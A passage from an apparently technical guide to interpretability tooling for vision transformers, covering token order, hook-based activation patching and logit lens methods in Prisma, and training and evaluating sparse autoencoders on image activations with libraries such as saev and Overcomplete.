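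Qwen's encoders merge squares of 2 by 2 patches, and they also change the order before the first block. The four patches of each square sit next to each other in the sequence. For a 256-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the grid has 16 columns, or eight columns of squares. If R and C are r and c divided by two and rounded down, the index is

4(8R + C) + 2(r mod 2) + (c mod 2)

where "mod 2" is the remainder after division by two. Row 3, column 4 lies in the square at R = 1, C = 2, and its index is 4 × 10 + 2 + 0 = 42. The row-by-row formula gives 52, which in this model is row 2, column 10. After the merge, the whole square becomes token 10. Qwen2.5-VL rearranges the squares once more so that it can compute attention within local windows.

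Qwen's encoders also join all the images in a batch into one long sequence with no batch dimension, so the second image's patches start where the first image's end.

The vision encoder of MiniMax M3 combines several of these complications. NVIDIA's documented configuration has patches that extend over time, three-dimensional rotary position embeddings, and an optional setting for compressing image tokens. At the default image size of 672 pixels and a patch size of 14, the encoder starts with a 48 by 48 grid of patches. The number of output tokens depends on the compression setting.

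### Checking the order in the model's code

Users can't infer the order of a model's tokens from its name or sequence length. For example, Hugging Face's version of the masked autoencoder, a ViT that learns by reconstructing hidden patches, drops three quarters of the patches by default, even at inference. The Base model with 16-pixel patches keeps 49 of its 196 patches, so with the class token its sequence has 50 tokens, the same as a ViT-B/32. The remaining patches are in random order, and the model returns an array called `ids_restore` that can be used to restore the original order.

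The token order can be found in the line of source code that joins the tokens. In the Hugging Face code for a DINO-type encoder, this is a `torch.cat` call with the class tokens first and the patch embeddings after them. A later call may insert registers. Some models, such as CaiT, a 2021 design from Meta, add the class token much later. CaiT runs most of its blocks on patches alone, so index 0 is a patch in those blocks and the class token in the last ones.

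Configuration settings can also be misleading. RADIO, an NVIDIA encoder trained to imitate several other models, can have a separate class token for each one. In vLLM, a package for running large models, RADIO adds register tokens until the total number of class and register tokens is a multiple of the `register_multiple` setting, but the documentation describes this setting as the number of register tokens. With three class tokens and a setting of 8, there are five registers, and the patches start at index 8.

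A simple experiment can confirm the order:

1. Take an image that already has the size the model expects and run the model on it.
2. Change the pixels of one patch and run the model again.
3. Compare the residual stream before block 0 in the two runs.

Attention hasn't moved any information between tokens yet, so only one position should differ. In a ViT-B/32, changing pixel rows 96 to 127 and columns 128 to 159 should affect only index 26. With a masked autoencoder, both runs need the same random order.

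### Selecting tokens by type

A user who knows the token order can separate the token types by array slicing. In DINOv2 with registers, `[:, 0]` selects the class token for every image in the batch, `[:, 1:5]` selects the registers and `[:, 5:]` selects the patches. Some libraries offer a named setting instead, mainly for choosing which activations are used to train a dictionary.

Prisma's setting covers the class token. Hugging Face's *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* describes a Prisma dictionary for the last block of a CLIP ViT-B/32. It lists "CLS Token Only: True" and a context size of 1, meaning one token per image. An entry of "False" would leave unclear whether the class token was included along with the patches. Other Prisma dictionaries give this information only in their names, and the wording varies. Several on Hugging Face have `patches_only` in the title, while another has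 `Spatial`.

The saev package has had a loader option with the values `cls`, `image` and `all`. The release notes for *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders*, a set of dictionaries for a CLIP ViT-L/14, list the "token type" as "all 257 image tokens", although one of the 257 is the class token.

Model libraries often record how many tokens come before the patches without distinguishing between them. Vis4D, a library for video and 3D perception, has a `num_prefix_tokens` setting with a default of 1. A value of 5 could mean one class token and four registers, or five class tokens. Vis4D also lets the user choose whether to classify from the first token or from an average over the image. With the average, changing a patch vector after the last attention layer affects the prediction, unlike in the standard ViT-B/32.

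DINOv2's own code comes closest to labeling tokens by type. Its final output gives the class token, registers and patches separate names, but a hook inside the model still receives a single array of 261 vectors.

These libraries have no common standard for labelling token types, probably because the hook system came from language models, where nearly every position holds the same kind of token. TransformerLens calls the position dimension `pos` and gives it no further labels. A yes-or-no setting for the class token was enough for the ViTs that Prisma first supported. That setting can't describe registers, several class tokens or merged patches, so anyone who shares stored activations should save with them the number of prefix tokens, the type of each one, the grid size and the patch order.

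## Caching, ablation, patching and visualisation in practice

Most experiments on a hooked ViT follow the same few steps. A researcher runs the model and stores its activations, writes a function that changes one of them, runs the model again with that function attached, and compares the class scores. Prisma takes this routine from TransformerLens, including the method names. The pseudocode below copies one attention head's output from a photograph of a dog into a run on a photograph of a cat:

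```
cat_logits = model(cat_image)
dog_logits, dog_cache = model.run_with_cache(dog_image)

name = "blocks.11.attn.hook_z"

def patch_head(z, hook):
    z[:, 0, 4, :] = dog_cache[name][:, 0, 4, :]
    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(cat_image,
                                  fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_head)])

before = cat_logits[0, COLLIE] - cat_logits[0, TABBY]
after = new_logits[0, COLLIE] - new_logits[0, TABBY]
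```

The index `[:, 0, 4, :]` selects the class token and head 4 for every image in the batch. `run_with_hooks` attaches the function for one run and then removes it. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook added directly to a hook point stays there until the user calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`.

Ablation changes only one line of the function. Setting `z[:, 0, 4, :] = 0` removes the head's output at the class token, and `z[:, :, 4, :] = 0` removes it at all 50 tokens. In block 11 the two edits give the same prediction, since no attention layer follows.

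The last two lines compare how much higher the model scores "Border Collie" than "tabby cat" before and after the edit. This score difference is more informative than the top label, which can stay the same after a large shift or change after a tiny one.

### The cat-dog switch

Joseph changed a classifier's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie" with this edit to head 4 of layer 11. Judging by its attention pattern, this head collects information from patches on the cat's ears and face.

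The edit comes very late in the model, where only the last MLP and the final normalisation separate the head's output from the class scores. The result therefore identifies a place where evidence about the animal reaches the class token, but not the earlier layers that detected ears and faces. Joseph lists the full cat-dog circuit as an open problem.

One pair of images can show that replacing this head's output is enough to change the answer for this image, but not that the head distinguishes cats from dogs in general. Joseph nicknames it the "Cat-Dog Decider Head" but leaves open whether it has the same effect in other images that contain both animals. Two photographs also differ in lighting, background and pose, and the patched vector may encode any of these differences. If the model's scores for the two labels were nearly tied before patching, many unrelated edits might have flipped the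 label, and a search through all 144 heads has many chances to find one.

Joseph's post calls the edit both activation patching and a "minimum ablation", but the two would support different conclusions. If setting the head's output to zero produces "Border Collie", the head was supplying evidence for the cat, and the evidence for the dog came from the rest of the model. If only a vector from a dog photograph does so, that vector probably carries evidence for the dog. Running both edits would distinguish these cases.

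Controls would also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models that also patches `hook_z`, uses two controls. The first takes the replacement activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if the original patch has a larger effect than both controls.

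In the cat and dog example, a researcher could take replacement vectors from images of several other dogs and a banana, and also patch the layer's other eleven heads. If the banana vector also changed the model's prediction for the cat image to "Border Collie", the effect would have little to do with dog features in the source image.

### Image pairs that differ in one object

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, avoided much of this problem by making their own images. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on 1,000 of these images to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten. A square fills exactly one patch and a rectangle fills three, so every patch is either all object or all background. The model reached 100 percent accuracy on the test images. They used an adapted version of Prisma for the patching experiments.

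In a typical pair, one image has two objects and the other has only the first. In the early layers, copying the second object's activation into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the first object's activation from the two-object run also changed the answer to two, even though that object looks the same in both images. By then its token held some information about the rest of the image. Patching the class token changed the answer only in the final layers.

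Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from one token's activation. By the middle layers, a probe could predict it from the class token with over 90 percent accuracy, even though patching the class token in those layers had no effect. They tentatively suggest that later attention layers keep writing new information into the class token. In the final layers, probes could also predict the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer had an effect. The architecture partly guarantees this, since the classification head doesn't use the image-patch tokens.

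Patching was less precise with more objects. In one pair, the first image had a rectangle and two squares, and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the first image into the second raised the count from one to two in layers 7 and 8, but never to three.

Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs, though all come from one model and one artificial task. Their finding about the class token fits the cat-dog switch, where the successful edit was also at the class token in the last block. It also suggests that a search limited to the class token would miss most of what happens earlier.

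### Direct logit attribution

Patching requires a new run for every edit. Direct logit attribution uses a single cached run to estimate how much each head and MLP contributed to a class score. With folded and centred weights, a head or MLP that added the vector c to the class token contributed

c · (w_tabby − w_collie) / σ

to the difference between the two logits. Here w_tabby and w_collie are the classification head's weight vectors for those classes, and σ is the standard deviation from the final normalisation.

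Prisma can do this for whole layers or for single attention heads. In Joseph's example, the scores for "tabby cat" and "Border Collie" begin to separate from the score for "banana" at the eighth layer.

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes directly to the class token. An early head that helps later heads find the cat's ears may have a contribution near zero, even though ablating it would change the answer. For a head in the last block, the direct contribution is closer to the full effect, because the head's output can have an indirect effect only through the last MLP and σ. The method takes little compute and is useful for choosing which late heads to patch, but it is a poor way to rule out early ones.

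### The emoji logit lens

The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and passes it directly to the classification head, skipping the remaining blocks. The head can also take patch tokens, because they have 768 numbers like the class token. Prisma's version applies the lens to every patch and shows each patch's top ImageNet class as an emoji on a grid over the image.

Joseph tried the method on a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. At the final layer, it labelled the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet". This produced a rough segmentation map, even though the model was trained only to give each image one label.

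The map's resolution is limited by the patch size, and every patch has to get one of 1,000 labels. The lens labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel". In another image it labelled children "abaya", a kind of robe, and Joseph suspects this was due to their ethnicity.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) had already measured how well this kind of readout works. On five images from each class of a dataset with outlined objects, 60.73 percent of patch tokens in the last block of a ViT-B/32 ranked the image's correct class first. Blocking attention between patches reduced the figure to 0.12 percent, about chance for 1,000 classes. A patch's label therefore depends heavily on information from other patches.

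The lens is limited as a segmentation tool because a patch labelled with the "cat" emoji may show only the sofa. Vilas and colleagues found that the lens ranked the object's class first for 71.91 percent of patches on the object, but also for 56.24 percent of patches outside it. Even after they removed the object's patches from the input, the class still ranked first for 38.68 percent of the remaining patches, presumably because the surroundings suggested it.

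In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) produced segmentation maps from CLIP by calculating how much each image position contributed to the output in the direction of a given text. These maps were more accurate than those from earlier methods. Joseph presents the emoji maps as extending this finding to ordinary classifiers, but the two methods measure different things, because a patch's own vector can resemble "cat" without adding anything to the final prediction.

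### Why early layers read poorly

In Joseph's layer-by-layer plots, the prediction read from the residual stream before block 9 is a dog, which is an animal but the wrong one. The correct answer, a cat, first appears in the reading before block 10. Earlier readings are mostly poor, which surprised both Joseph and a reader of the post.

One reason may be that the model hasn't computed the information yet. A patch enters the model as a projection of its pixels, and it takes several layers of attention to combine features such as an ear, a face and fur into a representation of a cat. Language models have an advantage because their input and output are both words, and many use the same matrix for both. In a ViT, nothing ties the input projection to the directions that represent classes.

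The information may also be present in a form that the classification head can't read. Joseph suggests that different layers may not use aligned directions, and recommends a tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer. Vilas and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. In some inner layers, linear probes identified the class more accurately than the direct readout did. But the probe scores were a poor indicator of which patches the model needed for its prediction. A tuned lens could also find information that the model doesn't use.

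Class labels give a limited view of activations. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), who thank Prisma's contributors for their support, turned activations into pictures instead. They used the CLIP encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that can draw a picture from a CLIP vector. When they decoded the residual stream directly, the picture began to resemble the input only around layer 30 of 48, so early layers were hard to read even without a fixed list of classes.

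The Diffusion Steering Lens was developed because direct decoding worked badly for single heads. It starts from a run on random noise and changes one head's output by 100 times the difference between its values on the real image and on the noise. All later heads and MLPs keep their outputs from the noise run, so the picture reflects only that head's direct contribution.

To test the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted a flower onto ImageNet photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures showed it. Ablating those heads moved the encoder's output further back towards the original photograph than ablating random heads did. This supports the method, but they warn that the method's strong steering may alter the content and that the image generator can add artefacts.

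### Looking at attention patterns

Prisma's attention viewer runs in a web browser and shows a head's attention as a 50 by 50 square beside the image, so the user can see which parts of the image a given patch attends to.

The first layer's heads have geometric attention patterns. Joseph names a Corner Head, an Edges Head and a Modulus Head, whose patterns follow the image's corners, its borders, and its rows or columns, respectively. In a seven by seven grid, patches in the same column are seven positions apart in the flattened sequence. For example, the patches in the same column as index 26 are at 5, 12, 19, 33, 40 and 47.

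The position embeddings are the most likely source of these patterns. A researcher could check this by running many different images, or a blank one, through the model. A pattern that depends only on position should stay nearly the same.

Joseph suggests that specialisation is common in ViTs, comparing these heads with CLIP heads that Gandelsman and colleagues found to specialise in properties such as colour and shape. The comparison is loose, since a first-layer head that follows columns may have little in common with a late-layer head that responds to colour. Finding out whether the Corner Head matters for classification would require ablating it.

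### How much memory a cache takes

A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens at 224 pixels. Its attention patterns for one image contain 12 × 12 × 197 × 197 = 5,588,496 numbers, which take up about 22 MB at 32 bits each. The same calculation for a ViT-B/32 gives 1.4 MB. Halving the patch side roughly quadruples the number of tokens, and the size of the patterns grows with the square of that number.

| Stored for one image, all 12 blocks | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
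|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each block | 1.8 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Attention patterns | 1.4 MB | 22.4 MB |
| MLP hidden units after the activation function | 7.4 MB | 29.0 MB |
| All thirteen standard hook points in each block | 34 MB | 168 MB |

The last row assumes that the cache keeps a separate copy of every array. At that rate, the cache for a batch of 64 images through a ViT-B/16 takes almost 11 GB, in addition to the memory for the model.

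The simplest way to shrink the cache is to use the `names_filter` argument of `run_with_cache`, which restricts it to chosen hook points. Storing only the class token saves much more. For the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the attention patterns of a ViT-B/16 would take up about 1.1 TB, while the class token's final residual vectors take up 154 MB.

### Practice models with one to four layers

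Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh trained Prisma's nine miniature ViTs. Eight use 16-pixel patches and have one to four layers, with two models at each depth, one with MLPs and one without. The ninth has three layers and uses 32-pixel patches, because the 197-by-197 attention maps from 16-pixel patches were too large to display easily in the viewer.

The one-layer models with an MLP classify 16 percent of ImageNet images correctly, and those without one classify 11 percent correctly. For the four-layer models, the figures are 33 and 17 percent. A single layer with an MLP is therefore about as accurate as four layers of attention alone. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

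The one-layer models are simple enough to analyse almost completely. The class token starts out the same for every image, so its query in the first attention layer is also the same. Its attention to a patch depends only on how well that patch's content and position match this fixed query, compared with the other patches. The class token also attends to the patches before any information has moved between them. Without an MLP, and leaving normalisation aside, each class score is a weighted sum of separate patch contributions.

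The small models can't replace a full ViT in every experiment. The best one misclassifies two thirds of images, and none has enough layers to reproduce the late change from dog to cat that Joseph saw with the logit lens. They are useful for tracing a whole computation by hand or testing a hook function before using it on a larger model.

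## Training sparse dictionaries on image activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from millions of activations, far more than a patching experiment needs. Training software therefore runs a large image collection through a pretrained ViT, collects the vectors at one hook point, fits the SAE to them, and tests how well the SAE reconstructs activations from other images. Vision libraries differ mainly in how many of these steps they handle and whether they save the activations between steps.

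### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be one activation, such as the 768 numbers at a patch token after one block of a ViT-B/32. In the form that *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses for ViTs, an SAE with n features computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc measures how strongly one feature is present, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result, f, is a list of n feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its activation, plus the bias b_dec. The dictionary size n is usually many times larger than the activation's width of 768.

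Training minimises this loss, averaged over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes feature activations towards zero with strength λ. Trainers usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every column, without making the features any sparser.

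Values of λ are hard to compare between projects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains 8,192 features with λ = 0.01, but multiplies λ by the mean feature activation instead of the sum. With the same reconstruction term, this makes the penalty 8,192 times weaker than in the formula above.

### Variants that control sparsity differently

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is active. If a single feature accounts for an activation of strength a, and the SAE estimates that strength as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the SAE misses the feature entirely. Several variants reduce or avoid this problem.

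| Variant | A feature stays active if | Main sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its value is positive | λ |
| Gated | a separate gate value is positive | λ |
| Top-K | its value is positive and among the k largest for that token | k |
| BatchTopK | its value is among the kB largest in a batch of B tokens | average k |
| JumpReLU | its value exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | λ, on the number of active features |

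A gated SAE uses a gate to select which features are active and estimates their strengths separately. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the strengths.

Top-K needs no sparsity penalty because the user sets the number of active features, k, directly. But it gives a patch of blank sky the same number of features as a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens as long as the batch average is k. In tests on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports better reconstructions than Top-K and results comparable to JumpReLU. After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold, since otherwise an image's features would depend on which other images were in the batch.

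### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture but predicts a layer's output y from that layer's input x, so the reconstruction error becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². For the MLP in a ViT block, x is the normalised residual stream that enters the MLP and y is the value at `hook_mlp_out`.

Training a transcoder instead of an SAE takes little extra code. The language-model trainer in OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* has separate settings for the input and output hooks. It trains an SAE if the hooks match and a transcoder if they differ. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies a related design to CLIP encoders, with an encoder at each layer and the MLP outputs as targets, so the trained network can replace the MLPs.

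A crosscoder reads several layers at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as learning one shared set of feature activations, with a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. With ℓ as the layer number, a ReLU version is

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ + b_enc)

x̂^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ f + b_dec^ℓ

A crosscoder's loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the layers. A feature that passes through six blocks unchanged can then take up one dictionary entry, where separate SAEs would learn it six times. The trainer has to supply the same token's activations from every layer at once, so a crosscoder on all twelve blocks needs twelve times as much activation data as an SAE on one.

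### Choosing tokens

After choosing a layer and hook point, the user decides which tokens to train on. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the paper behind saev, uses randomly sampled patch activations from one layer's residual stream.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on class tokens leaves much less data than training it on all tokens. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so one pass through a ViT-B/32 yields 64 million tokens, of which only 1.28 million are class tokens. A dictionary of 49,152 features would get 26 class tokens per feature, so a class-token SAE needs many passes over the same images. If the SAE trains on all tokens, 98 percent of its examples are patches, and class-token features must share the dictionary with patch features.

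### Storing activations or recomputing them

At 32 bits per number, the activations from one layer of a ViT-B/32 take up

1,280,000 images × 50 tokens × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 197 GB

A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens per image, which raises the total to about 775 GB. The *Guide*, the current saev manual from Ohio State University's NLP group, gives a lower figure of 723 GB, mainly because it rounds ImageNet down to 1.2 million images. A CLIP ViT-L/14 has 257 tokens of 1,024 numbers each and needs about 1.35 TB per layer. Storing the activations as 16-bit numbers halves all of these figures. The class tokens of a ViT-B/32 alone take up less than 4 GB and fit in memory.

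Storing activations lets a researcher run the ViT once and then train many SAEs. According to the saev manual, reading from disk is usually the bottleneck, so the package can train several SAEs on each batch it loads. For example, it can train six SAEs, covering three values of λ and two dictionary sizes, while reading the data once. Settings that change the data, such as the batch size, still require a separate run.

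Loading order also matters because patches from the same image tend to resemble each other. If the loader read them in sequence, a batch might contain mostly grass patches. saev shuffles the activations and logs how evenly each batch samples images and patch positions, where 1.0 is perfectly even.

The alternative is to compute activations during training and discard them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does this in its language-model trainer, Sparsify. According to the documentation, as copied in a GitHub fork, this method needs no storage, but every new trial has to run the model again.

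Running a small ViT such as ViT-B/32 takes roughly 9 billion arithmetic operations per image, while training a 49,152-feature SAE on the resulting 50 tokens takes about 20 billion if the code doesn't exploit sparsity. Recomputing activations therefore adds less than half to the compute needed to train one SAE. Storing them is better for repeated trials or larger encoders.

### Normalisation and features that never fire

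Activations vary in size between models and layers, so a learning rate and λ that work for one layer may fail on another. One remedy is to divide every activation by a single number, chosen so that their average squared length equals the width of the residual stream. *Module saev* documents this method but warns of a bug in saev's normalisation and advises users to turn normalisation off. The OSU NLP Group's later *Package saev* repeats the warning.

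Subtracting the average activation can matter more, because it affects how many features die. A dead feature never activates on any input, so its encoder weights receive no gradient and ordinary training can't revive it.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the moment before training starts. In some models, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Write μ for the average activation and w for a feature's encoder row. With the biases at zero, the feature's value before the ReLU is

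w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, the feature can't fire on any image, and if it is strongly positive, the feature fires on all of them.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. They first rescale each token's activation, since differences in size between tokens, which are largest in ViTs, would otherwise hide the effect. For 100,000 test activations, they derive the share of features that start out permanently negative as

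Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20 percent at γ = 5 and 39 percent at γ = 15, and it can't exceed half. A Top-K SAE can lose far more, because the same k features may win on every input. With k = 64 and 49,152 features, the limit is 99.9 percent.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for Top-K. For every language model, at least one training run produced an SAE with no dead features, but for many vision and protein models, most features died even under the best settings. Subtracting μ removed the deaths caused by these outliers in every model tested. On DINOv3, it also produced features that were more specific to one concept. Initialising b_dec to μ gives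 the same starting point.

Most older remedies act after a feature has died:

- Resampling periodically gives dead features new weights, aimed at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.
- Ghost gradients train the dead features to predict the remaining error x − x̂. They replace the ReLU with an exponential for this step, so that the gradient doesn't vanish.
- AuxK adds a loss for how well a selection of dead features reconstructs the same error.

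AuxK left at least 75 percent of features dead in the worst cases that Simon and colleagues tested. It helps features that fall outside the Top-K, but permanently negative ones recover only as training slowly moves the bias toward μ. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains the SAE's weights during training, which reduced dead features to near zero on two language models without any of these remedies.

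The ViT's own training also affects how SAEs behave. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* compares 64 small ViTs trained on traffic signs and identifies weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, as the strongest influence. In deep layers, SAEs with fewer dead features tended to preserve the model's predictions better.

### Prisma's recipe

Prisma's standard dictionary is 64 times as wide as the activation, which gives 49,152 features for a ViT-B/32. The encoder and decoder matrices hold 75.5 million weights, so an SAE for one layer is almost as large as the whole ViT. The recipe uses one pass over ImageNet in batches of 4,096. If the batch size counts tokens, training on all 50 tokens per image takes about 15,600 steps.

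The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detects the same direction that it writes. The recipe uses ghost gradients to guard against dead features.

Some released dictionaries had longer training runs, according to their model cards. *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) lists ten epochs for a ReLU SAE on all 50 tokens of layer 8. The learning rate rises to 0.0004 over 200 steps and then falls along a cosine curve.

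The class-token dictionary for layer 11 trained for even longer. Its Hugging Face card lists 110,178,304 training images, or 86 passes over ImageNet, and the run took about five hours. The card doesn't state the SAE type, but it was probably Top-K with k = 64, since exactly 64 features were active and the L1 loss was zero. If so, the L1 coefficient of 0.3 listed on the card had no effect. For reproducing a Prisma dictionary, its own card and training log are a better starting point than the general recipe, which may not match.

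### saev and Overcomplete

OSU NLP Group's *saev* builds on Hugo Fry's adaptation of Joseph Bloom's code to images. In *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, Fry used ImageNet to train an SAE on a CLIP ViT. According to the saev documentation, this was the first public SAE on a ViT. One reader who tried to repeat the experiment estimated that training would take about a week.

The Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete*, which Thomas Fel wrote at Harvard, starts later in the pipeline, with activations that the user supplies as a PyTorch tensor. The user also chooses a dictionary method and writes the loss function. The documented example has 16,000 features with k = 10 and uses only reconstruction error as its loss.

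| | saev | Overcomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders, with instructions for adding others | Any model whose activations the user can supply |
| Dictionary methods | ReLU SAEs in the documented examples, with an optional Matryoshka objective | ReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and several kinds of matrix factorisation |
| Activations | Files on disk, with a record of the model, layers and token count | Tensors from the user's own code |
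| Viewing features | Images with highlighted patches, and a web app in earlier versions | A visualisation module for notebooks |

The Matryoshka objective in saev trains nested dictionaries, so the first few hundred features have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. This encourages the early features to represent broad concepts and the later ones to add detail.

saev's viewer finds the 128 patches that activate each feature most strongly and highlights them in their original images. This is only possible because the package keeps each activation linked to its image and position. Overcomplete never needs to know where a vector came from, so its users have to keep track of this themselves. In exchange, they can compare an SAE with matrix factorisation on the same data by changing a few lines. In Kempner Institute's *Vanilla SAE*, the encoder also returns each feature's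 value before the ReLU, which is useful for finding features that come close to firing but never do.

Overcomplete's package page recommends Prisma to vision researchers for caching activations, and an Overcomplete SAE can take a tensor cached with Prisma directly as input.

### Using language-model trainers on images

An SAE can train on vectors from either words or image patches, so only the code that collects the activations has to change. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists dictionary_learning, Overcomplete and Sparsify as trainers for both language and vision activations, but describes SAELens as focused on language models. In the SAELens manual, *Training SAEs* (Decode Research), the class that runs training is called `LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner`.

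Users working with images can keep the training code in the dictionary_learning package, but they have to replace its `ActivationBuffer`. According to the package's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the buffer takes a language model and a stream of text. It stores activations in memory and refills itself when half of them are gone.

The repository *sae for vlm* trains sparse dictionaries on image activations, using its own scripts to save the activations from CLIP, DINO and SigLIP. On Hugging Face, *Decoding Bias in Vision-Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* hosts Top-K and BatchTopK SAEs from a thesis that also used the dictionary_learning library on ImageNet.

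Reusing the package gives image researchers access to more variants. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* reports eight tested types of SAE and recommends BatchTopK as a default. According to Karvonen, training six SAEs with 16,000 features each on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B takes about six hours on a consumer graphics card and costs $1.20. Each of those SAEs has fewer features than a standard Prisma SAE but about as many weights, because Gemma's activations are three times as wide. One ImageNet pass through a ViT-B/32 produces 64 million tokens, so training an SAE on them should take less than an hour on the same card if image loading keeps up.

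Code has also moved from vision to language. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025), a library for language models, takes most of its 15 concept-learning methods from Overcomplete.

### Putting the reconstruction back with HookedSAEViT

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept the information the ViT uses. To test this, a researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction and lets the model finish its run. With ordinary hooks, the pseudocode is short:

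```
def splice(x, hook):
    return sae.decode(sae.encode(x))

logits = model.run_with_hooks(images,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_resid_post", splice)])
```

Prisma's HookedSAEViT is a version of HookedViT with SAEs attached at chosen hook points. At each point, the SAE replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, and all later blocks compute from x̂. An SAE trained only on the class token should replace only the activation at position 0, the class token's position, because it wasn't trained to reconstruct patch activations.

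The researcher can also edit f before decoding, for example by setting one feature f_j to zero. Decoding then changes the activation through both this edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding x − x̂ from the unedited run to the decoder's output cancels the error. This leaves x minus f_j d_j, where d_j is the feature's decoder column, so any change in the prediction comes from that feature alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues go further in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They analyse 6,600 features across all layers, then replace a ViT's computations with SAE features in the residual stream.

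### L0, explained variance and cross-entropy recovered

L0 is the average number of features active per token. An L0 of 64 in a dictionary of 49,152 features means about 0.13 percent are active on an average token. For a Top-K SAE, L0 is at most k, while for a ReLU SAE it depends on λ, and the user can determine it only by training the SAE.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the average activation x̄:

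1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. Multiplying all the activations by ten makes the squared error a hundred times larger but leaves this score unchanged, which is why the aircraft study prefers it. The score can overstate how well an SAE trained on several token types reconstructs them. If class tokens and patches have very different averages, the SAE raises its score just by telling them apart.

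Cross-entropy recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The measure uses three runs on the same images:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified ViT, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 1.0, 1.3 and 6.9, the SAE recovers 5.6 / 5.9, or 95 percent, even though the loss has risen by 30 percent. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a mediocre SAE can get a high score, so L_SAE and L_model are worth reporting as well. The score exceeds 100 percent if the reconstruction lowers the loss, as some of Prisma's SAE reconstructions do.

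*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that structural measures carry over from text to images, but functional ones need adapting. A language model's loss comes from predicting the next word, but an image encoder may have no comparable task. For CLIP, a researcher can compare each image with captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and turn the similarities into probabilities. A DINO encoder needs a separately trained classifier, so the score depends partly on that classifier.

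In a ViT that predicts from the class token, cross-entropy recovered at the output of the last block (`blocks.11.hook_resid_post`) measures only how well the SAE reconstructs that token, even if the SAE was trained on all 50 tokens. If the SAE replaces only patch tokens there, all three losses are equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

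## Pretrained vision dictionaries and what their measurements show

Users have to match a pretrained dictionary to the encoder weights, layer, hook point and token type it was trained on. The released dictionaries cover only some of these combinations, and their published scores are hard to compare.

### What can be downloaded

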